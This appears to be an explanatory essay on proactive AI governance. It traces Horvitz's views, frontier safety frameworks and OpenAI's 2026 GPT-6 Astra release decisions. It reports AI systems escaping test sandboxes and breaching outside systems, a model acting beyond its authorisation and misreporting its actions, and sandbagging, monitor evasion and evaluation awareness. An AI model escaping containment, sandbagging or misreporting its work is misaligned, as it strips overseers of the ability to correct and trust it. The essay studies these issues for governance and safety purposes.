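# Proactive governance of AI deployment as an answer to fears of losing control

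## What does it mean to field AI systems proactively?

Proactive governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means setting conditions on a system's use before harm occurs, based on its expected capabilities and risks. Its supporters offer it as an answer to the old fear that people will build machines they can no longer control. In January 2015, Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who then ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory in Redmond, gave that answer in a video marking his Feigenbaum Prize, an AI research award from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He discussed the concern that people might one day lose control of certain kinds of intelligences and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He predicted that "we will be very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems" and thought the benefits would reach every part of life.

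Fielding an AI system means putting it to use, which is now usually called deployment. Deployment is external when customers or the public use the system and internal when only its developer does.

The press presented Horvitz's view as a rebuttal of prominent warnings about AI, though the two sides disagreed more about how likely the worst outcome was than about whether to prepare for it. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* contrasted him with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned a month earlier that such machines could end the human race, and with Elon Musk, who had called AI the greatest "existential threat" to humankind. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* drew the same contrast, and HuffPost's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* added Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, to the worried side.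 But Hawking and Musk had just signed an open letter asking researchers to make AI "robust and beneficial". In his own post about the prize, Horvitz asked for assurance that systems controlling cars or surgical robots would behave safely in unforeseen situations, and urged his colleagues to be proactive with research and recommendations.

Horvitz's 2015 statement is incomplete as an argument. He predicted how people would behave but did not specify who "we" are or what they would do. He also spoke as an executive of a company with an AI product, the voice assistant Cortana, and he told the BBC that AI would be the next, and perhaps the last, lasting "competitive battlefield" among the big technology firms. Such competition gives each firm a reason to field its systems quickly.

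### From the 2009 study to the 2026 editorial

As president of the AAAI, Horvitz convened a panel of leading AI researchers in 2008 to study the long-term future of their field. Under its terms of reference, which the AAAI still publishes, the panel was to respond to concerns about the loss of human control over computer-based intelligences. It was also to consider what people might do proactively to improve the outcome, through "preparatory analysis, practices, or machinery".

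The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the chairs' interim report (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described overall scepticism about a large-scale loss of control. The members were equally sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and suggested that scientists explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. They still saw value in research on how to verify the range of behaviours of a complex system, to reduce surprises. They also recommended defensive work in security and intrusion detection against criminal uses of AI, although the chairs knew of no criminal attempts so far. This is a clear early case of acting ahead of harm. The panel proposed research, outreach and vigilance, but no conditions that a developer would have to meet before putting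 a system to use.

The panel was calm partly because of the field's pace. The choice of Asilomar recalled the 1975 meeting where molecular biologists debated the risks of recombinant DNA during a moratorium on their own experiments. But Horvitz and Selman limited the comparison, because the biologists had faced a sudden new power to modify genetic material, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that some of its own practitioners found disappointing. Bart Selman, the co-chair, later told an audience that the panel had seen no great urgency, but that five years on a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he says the main reason was that machine perception had finally started to work.

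In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the framing memo for a long-term research programme at Stanford University, Horvitz (2014) asked how people might lose control of AI, whether slowly or quickly, and what they might do proactively to make that less likely. He thought the study would be worthwhile even if it only showed that these fears were baseless. But he also argued that slow adoption of AI methods that already work, in healthcare for instance, causes avoidable deaths, and he expected such losses to continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced about AI.

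*Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), by Eric Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, describes the risk of losing control as very small and far off, but still calls for computer scientists to investigate it. Most of the article concerns nearer problems: programming errors, cyberattacks, systems that carry out commands too literally, clumsy handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. Horvitz and Dietterich also observed that a system with access to weapons, financial markets or equipment for synthesising molecules would not need to be particularly intelligent to be dangerous. That observation has aged well, and it means that a system's access matters as well as its intelligence. They were more relaxed about timing, writing that researchers would have to develop and adopt safety practices if study revealed a significant risk. This approach works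 only if researchers discover the risk early enough to act on it.

He later put more weight on that condition. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) wrote that AI capabilities were emerging faster than scientists' understanding of the principles behind them. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2025, he was still hopeful about what AI could do for people, provided they make the right choices, according to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025). In June 2026 Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL published an editorial in *Science*, "A narrowing window to understand AI". *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026), a philosophical essay on the editorial, quotes its central warning that without sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible,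 people may come to depend on systems they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". Horvitz was now calling for the effort he had expected in 2015, and warning that little time was left for it.

### Degrees of losing control, and three routes to it

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, or can do so only at very high cost. Writers have used the phrase for everything from a misbehaving program to the end of humanity, which makes it hard to write rules about. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is an attempt to sort this out. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception and misaligned goals in advanced AI models, reviewed 130 works and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them. It then compared the scenarios on two dimensions: severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly,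 and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The scenarios fell into three bands:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but stays below the level of economic damage at which United States agencies speak of a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
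- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and ends in human extinction.

The scale grades outcomes, so it does not correspond exactly to loss of control. If humanity survived but could never again correct the systems that run its institutions, most people would call that a loss of control, yet it is too permanent for the Bounded band and falls short of the Strict one. The scale is still useful because it separates accidents that leave no survivors from those a society can learn from.

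Apollo Research also describes a "state of vulnerability", which bears more directly on how people field systems. This state exists when at least one highly advanced system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and access that a single trigger could cause a Bounded or Strict event. The trigger might be a goal that the system's makers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Because the state can exist before any catastrophe, a proactive developer or government can look for it and try to avoid it while everything still appears to be going well.

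One way people could lose control of AI is for a system to act against its instructions. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues from computer science, law and other fields explain how this can happen without any ill will on the developer's part. Developers train a system by rewarding it for certain results, but the reward rarely captures everything they want, so the system may learn to earn it without doing what they intended. Training data also never cover every situation, and a system that behaved well in training may pursue something else in new surroundings. In 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz gave the example of a self-driving car that is told to get to the airport "as quickly as possible" and drives there at 125 miles an hour. A more serious case is a system skilled enough at hacking and persuasion to resist correction, for example by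 copying itself to other computers. Part of this has already happened, as Holz recounts in *Who checks what AI can do?*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had got beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems.

The second route is dependence, which requires no disobedience. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI systems don't need to plot for influence if people hand it to them. Once a system works faster and more cheaply than staff do, a company, government or army that insists on checking each decision will fall behind rivals that have stopped checking. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. People can still switch the system off, but they lose the knowledge they would need to do so well. Aviation provides a small-scale precedent. Dietterich and Horvitz mention accidents linked to misunderstandings when pilots took over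 from an autopilot, and explain that an operator who has not been watching closely lacks a detailed picture of the situation.

AI systems could also build other AI systems faster than people can check the results. This is called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when no human takes part. The 2009 panel doubted that it would have dramatic results. In 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz argued that a runaway process conflicted with what computer scientists knew about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms, although they allowed that self-design might bring significant jumps. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues pointed to AI assistants that helped to write programs, collect data and design chips. If TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* summarises the 2026 editorial correctly, Horvitz has also changed his position and holds that AI systems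 now design and refine other AI systems. People could lose control if each successor is ready before anyone has understood its predecessor, because they would always be testing an outdated model.

Horvitz's 2015 promise of proactive fielding addresses some of these routes better than others. Careful fielding can do much to limit disobedience, because whoever deploys a system decides what it can access. It can also limit dependence somewhat, if people are willing to give up some speed. But AI research by AI systems happens inside the developer's organization, before anyone has fielded a system in the sense Horvitz's listeners would have understood.

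### Acting early, acting late

Governance here includes more than law. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covers norms, policies, processes and institutions that affect the research, development, deployment and use of AI systems. Governance can be reactive, proactive or precautionary, depending on when people choose to act. For example, a company might want to sell an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) with access to its customers' computer networks. Under reactive governance, the product goes on sale, and the authorities investigate, award damages and tighten the rules after a break-in. Under proactive governance, the company tests the agent's hacking ability before release, gives it only the access it needs, and prepares a way to switch it off. Precautionary governance keeps the agent off the market until the company has shown that the risk is acceptable.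 Reactive governance works well enough for most software, where failures are visible and a company can issue a fix, but it is of little use against irreversible harms.

David Collingridge described a difficulty with acting early in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related problem for governments, the evidence dilemma. If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a capability may arrive before they have prepared for it. Collingridge was worried about how hard an established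 technology is to change, while the evidence dilemma arises because AI advances in jumps and the science lags behind.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million now and $10 million once customers have built their work around the system, and let p be the chance that it will prove necessary. Acting now costs $1 million whether or not the precaution proves necessary. Waiting costs $10 million with probability p and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10p million dollars. Waiting therefore costs less on average only when p is below 10%. In general, the break-even chance is the early cost divided by the late cost.

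This assumes that late action always works. Suppose it fails one time in five, causing a loss of 1,000 units when it does. The average loss from being caught unprepared is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 208 units, and the break-even chance drops from 10% to 1/208, or about 0.5%. Someone who thinks the danger quite improbable, as the Asilomar panel did, may still have good reason to take the precaution. The method breaks down if the possible loss has no limit, because any chance of it then justifies any precaution, however large. Critics of precautionary thinking often make this complaint, and they have a point.

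Other assumptions favour waiting. People who design a measure before they know the harm may design the wrong one, which is Collingridge's early difficulty. If the early measure works only half the time, the break-even chance doubles, to 20% where late repair is certain to work and to roughly 1% where it may fail. The loss from the precaution may also be far more than 1 unit. Horvitz's 2014 memo is relevant here, because holding back a useful medical system also harms people. If the precaution means a loss of 5 units and a late repair that is certain to work means a loss of 10, waiting has the lower expected loss unless the chance of needing the precaution exceeds 50%.

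So neither a low probability of disaster nor a large possible loss is enough to decide the question. Much depends on whether people could still correct a system at a late stage, and whether they would notice in time that they needed to. A longer adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, helps with both by giving society time to prepare.

### "Proactive, adaptive governance"

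Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon, and they call for "proactive, adaptive governance". To be proactive, developers would have to address the risks of next-generation systems before taking any high-risk step. The governance would adapt through rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Such a milestone is called a capability threshold, a defined level of ability that triggers stricter safeguards or a halt.

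This design is attractive because people who disagree about the future can agree on the rule. A sceptic who expects no dangerous capability for decades gives up little by accepting strict duties that begin only when one appears. In the calculation above, a threshold puts off most of the early burden until the probability has visibly risen.

Thresholds depend on accurate measurement, however. One common measure of general ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled human would take. For particular dangers such as hacking or help with weapons, developers run specific tests. Bengio and colleagues concede that these tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that failed in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one, or after further training,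 and an advanced model might behave differently when it is being evaluated. They conclude that anyone who relies on a model staying below a threshold must leave a wide safety margin. Otherwise, the milestone might pass unnoticed and the automatic rule would take effect too late.

Their second proposal shifts the burden of proof to the developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They reject the presumption that such a model is safe until someone proves otherwise. The developer would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already do this. This requirement makes the programme precautionary rather than proactive, at least for the strongest systems. Most of the programme would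 not apply to small, predictable models.

Under this scheme, governments would protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports and keep a register of frontier systems. They would also require developers to give outside auditors on-site access, including to the model's inner workings, from the start of development. These auditors would be much like embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. For systems that might escape human control, governments should be ready to license development, limit the systems' autonomy in important social roles, and halt work until protections exist. Until such laws are in place, companies should publish "if-then" commitments. Safety frameworks take this form, as published rules that link levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards a developer must have in place. Bengio and colleagues also want large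 technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. When they wrote, safety accounted for an estimated 1–3% of AI publications.

The case for the programme rests mostly on the claim that the downsides are lopsided, which its proponents assert without an estimate. They admit that researchers disagree about how extreme risks would arise, and that technical work may not solve the underlying problems in time. Opponents can fairly reply that a licensing system built on immature tests might burden useful work and still miss the dangerous model. But the programme specifies who has to do what, and when, which Horvitz left open in 2015. It also shows how much opinion among researchers had changed. Sheila McIlraith sat on the Asilomar panel, which recommended study and outreach, and fifteen years later she was among the 25 researchers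 who asked for enforceable duties.

### Where a measure can act

Training is the earliest point at which to intervene. A developer can decline to build a model or stop partway, and proposals to slow the growth of capability also apply at this stage. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the news site Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Aligning a system means making it pursue the goals its makers intend. Suleyman's condition is considerably stricter than the care in fielding that his colleague Horvitz spoke of in 2015, although a remark in an interview is not binding. A measure at this stage can block all three routes to a loss of control, but it has to rely on prediction because the model does not exist yet.

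The next stage is internal use, when a developer's staff can put a new model to work before any customer has heard of it, for instance on the code of its successor. Outsiders see very little of this. Holz observes that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered or verified the incidents of 2026 if the companies had not disclosed them.

Most people would understand fielding as release. The developer decides who gets the model and what the model may do for them. In a staged release, it first gives access to a small vetted group, then widens access as evidence and safeguards improve. Apollo Research proposes that whoever deploys a system look at three things outside the model itself. The first is the deployment context, which includes whether the setting is high-stakes, such as a power grid or an army, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. The second is the system's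 affordances, the actions that its tools and surroundings make possible, each of which the task should require. The third is its permissions, which should be the fewest that allow it to do the job. This approach is useful because people can apply it today, without first settling how capable a model is. Apollo Research expects commercial and strategic pressure to weaken these limits over time, as users ask for systems that can do more.

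After release, control of an AI system depends on watching and correcting it. Monitorability, meaning how well a developer can tell what a model is doing from its outputs, reasoning and actions, limits both, and the loss of understanding that Horvitz and West fear would do the most harm here. Dietterich and Horvitz had already suggested in 2015 that a second process should continually check a system's actions against its designer's intentions, and intervene or raise an alarm. Customers also come to rely on the system, so withdrawing it gets harder with each month of use. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer cannot withdraw access, so it must set any conditions before it publishes the files.

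## How does a developer decide whether a model may be released?

Large developers now use their own safety frameworks to decide whether to release a model. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the if-then rule at the core of a framework as a pair of thresholds. If a measure of danger reaches a certain level, a measure of protection has to reach a matching level. If the developer cannot provide that protection, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

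### From a named danger to a decision

The developer begins by naming a capability that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets High and Critical thresholds for each. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Because "many" leaves room for judgement, two careful evaluators could disagree about the same results.

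Next, the developer tests the model. The test has to bring out the most the model can do, because attackers will try to do the same. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists this "full capability elicitation" among the features that developers' policies share. Evaluators give the model good tools and relax the safeguards that would make it refuse.

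The result determines which safeguards the model needs. At OpenAI, a model rated High needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, since it could do serious damage before any customer has used it. The developer then has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state in advance the largest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity, but they found that companies mostly rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can check whether the safeguards are sufficient. Finally, the company makes its decision and publishes its reasoning, usually in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards.

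### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, treats loss of control as a danger in its own right and sets a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A system crosses this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. It recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee that it will.

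Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research. It would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It would also consider it crossed if AI progress, probably because of automation, reached twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant AI help. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold a year. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

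In July Anthropic added that steady progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if only AI tools were keeping it steady. Suppose progress would have dropped to half its usual rate, but AI tools restored it. Half of all progress would then depend on AI, and the threshold would still not be crossed. Anthropic wants to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, and a steady trend is no sign of one. That is reasonable for judging speed, but people can also lose control of research that advances at a constant pace, if machines do more of it and fewer people understand the results.

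OpenAI does not track loss of control as a separate category. Its framework addresses the danger through safeguards, because a model that is good at hacking could do harm without any malicious user. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but judged the proposed safeguards inadequate and objected that the framework sets no level of assurance they must reach. For automated research, OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running. Anthropic's top threshold requires a twofold acceleration, compared with OpenAI's fivefold, although the two are measured from different baselines. In September 2026 OpenAI also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement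 "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets these levels for models that accelerate or automate AI research, and more exploratory levels for models that might work out how to evade human control. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the frontier model it announced that autumn, also has a section on AI control, which covers monitoring the model and preventing harmful actions.

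Insiders make the decision at all three companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company. If their case depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk that rivals already create, the board and the trust must both approve it. Outside reviewers may publicly criticise Anthropic's risk reports but have no veto. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body judges whether the safety case is adequate.

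At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached a critical capability level may not go on general release until the company's governance body accepts the safety case for it. At OpenAI, insufficient safeguards would block the release of a model with High capability, and both the release and further development of one with Critical capability. A high capability score alone does not block release. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, but it dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026. It now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model past the automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained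 the catastrophic risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

The most likely situation is between these, a close race in which some companies are careless. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay in that case, although Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. The argument has some force, but any developer in a race can make it, so outsiders cannot predict from the policy what Anthropic would do.

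### GPT-6 Astra, August to November 2026

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra is the fullest public example of the method. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it.

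In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though Astra was not one of those agents. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI was therefore judging its most dangerous model so far by rules it already considered too narrow.

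On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). Under expert supervision, it also broke out of the protected area of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

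OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were adequate. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, a large improvement on Sol's 59%. Still, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has other safeguards. Automated classifiers look for misuse, and the model applies stricter limits to accounts that seem risky. The company concluded that these layers "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

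OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme had access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that these limits also stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted.

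The release came 27 days after the first public doubt. The framework worked as its designers intended, in that reaching a threshold triggered stricter security before anyone outside OpenAI had the model. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the published tests, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient, and it had a commercial interest in releasing the model. Outside evidence is less reassuring because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports this finding and adds that the attacks were simulated and touched no real systems.

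A Critical rating has not prevented the release of later models either. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model with the same rating, to a small group of vetted customers. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped to write working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI argues that defenders need such a tool before attackers have one. Under its framework, then, the company can release even a model with the highest rating, and the rating determines how and to whom.

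### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also reported what it had done less accurately than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation and on communicating with users, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

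The model had these faults but had also become less "lazy", OpenAI's word for giving up before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. For example, a locked file may be an obstacle the user wants the agent to get around or a limit it must respect, and training that rewards finished work will favour getting around it.

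OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra even though it had crossed the highest capability threshold, but withheld its successor because of how it behaved. This is encouraging for anyone concerned about loss of control, because an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its actions is an early form of that problem. Withholding the model was also expensive, which makes the decision more credible than a statement of principle. But OpenAI has not published the standard it applied or how far the successor fell short, so nobody else can tell whether GPT-6 Astra met that standard easily or barely.

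By November OpenAI had made this kind of judgement more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The company had also introduced safety cases.

### What a safety case contains

In a safety case, the developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and states the assumptions the argument depends on. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument for frontier models: that the model cannot do the harmful thing (inability), that it might be able to but the safeguards would stop it (control), and that it is unlikely to try (alignment).

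OpenAI's published results on Astra are enough to sketch a case that, when a business uses it as a coding agent, it will not break into anyone else's computers. An inability argument fails because Astra can write working attacks. An alignment argument has some evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment with decoys, where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's rejection of an action. For the control argument, OpenAI can point to the classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions during use and stop it if it seems to exceed its authority.

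The case must then address doubts about whether the decoys resembled the temptations an agent meets in a real company, and whether the monitor would notice an agent that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning. A good case also lists the findings that would overturn it, such as a confirmed break-in attempt by a customer's agent.

The risk depends heavily on whether the arguments in a safety case fail independently. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent attempts a break-in in 1 task out of 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 attempt in 10. If the two are unrelated, a million tasks lead to 100 undetected attempts. But if the agent only tries when it can tell that the monitor will miss it, all 1,000 attempts go undetected. A safety case at least requires the developer to state which situation it is assuming, whereas a checklist of safeguards would look the same in both.

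Anthropic has moved in this direction too. It used to list the controls for each future level of capability, but found this "overly rigid" and now asks what a developer would have to argue. The new approach can accommodate methods not yet invented, but it is also easier to interpret loosely. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Developers can also write safety cases for training runs, before there is a finished model to test.

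### What tests can and cannot establish

Most of the evidence for a release decision comes from tests. Tests can reveal an ability but, as Bengio and colleagues conceded, cannot reliably rule one out. The same applies to bad behaviour. A model that misbehaves in 3% of situations has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row, yet it would misbehave about 30,000 times in a million tasks.

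Anthropic's original policy included a safety buffer, a sixfold margin in effective computing power, meant to trigger the rules while models were still well short of the danger. In 2024 Anthropic removed the figure because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be, and instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. OpenAI's approach in August was better because it treated "cannot rule out" as sufficient reason to act. This put the burden of uncertainty on the developer, much as Bengio and colleagues had asked in 2024. The standard works for capabilities, because a weak model plainly lacks them. It would be harder to apply to misbehaviour, because no number of tests can rule that out completely, and a developer that acted on every such doubt would never release anything.

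The arithmetic above also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or deliberately underperform to hide an ability. Researchers call the recognition evaluation awareness and the deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Google assesses Gemini 4 Argon for both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does not give the rate at which Astra recognised tests, but it reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there.

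OpenAI replies that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that without such instructions Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. OpenAI is right to distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. But the evidence about what Astra tends to do also comes from evaluations, which can be hard to interpret. In the decoy test, for example, a model could score zero either because it doesn't tend to cheat or because it recognised the decoys.

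In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This modest result is stronger evidence than the perfect one because a model has more difficulty telling simulated real work from actual use. But fewer flags could mean either that Astra behaves better or that its reasoning reveals less, and OpenAI reports that its reasoning has become less revealing. The company accepts that it needs ways to audit a model that do not depend on the model's written reasoning, and it monitors Astra after release as a further protection.

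Anthropic expects the problem to grow. It will not guarantee that it can always meet its own standard on sabotage, because AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, it wants developers to check whether those systems have tampered with the evidence. It also wants outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead. These requirements are sensible, but they set a standard of proof without explaining how to meet it. Tests can still expose a model's faults, however. OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra misreporting its own actions, and the company acted on the findings.

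In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that for some systems no test is both safe and informative. They are concerned about long-term planning agents, which choose the actions they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. If the goal is to collect reward and people can withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to remove their power to do so if it ever gets the chance, and its best plan until then is to behave well.

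To learn what such an agent would do with a real opportunity to escape, an evaluator can give it either a real opportunity or a fake one. If the opportunity is real, a failed test may be the disaster itself, but an agent capable enough to be dangerous may recognize a fake one and behave. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should control the resources needed to build them. On this view, testing under a safety framework comes too late, because the model already exists.

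The argument is convincing for the agents it describes, but it is less clear that current models are such agents. Developers train models like Astra by rewarding results, but this does not necessarily give a model the goal of continuing to collect rewards for years. Evaluators may also learn something from weaker versions, which cannot yet tell when they are being tested, although a stronger successor might behave differently.

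Developers cannot verify a model's aims, so they try to make testing safe by containing the model. In its November account, OpenAI describes training frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, while teams of its strongest models try to break out. The isolation also has to contain the agent being trained. On 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network controls. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

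## What does releasing a model in stages achieve?

Developers usually release a model in stages after it passes their safety review. Their own staff use it first, then vetted partners, then paying customers, then the general public. Some developers then publish the model's weights (its trained parameters).

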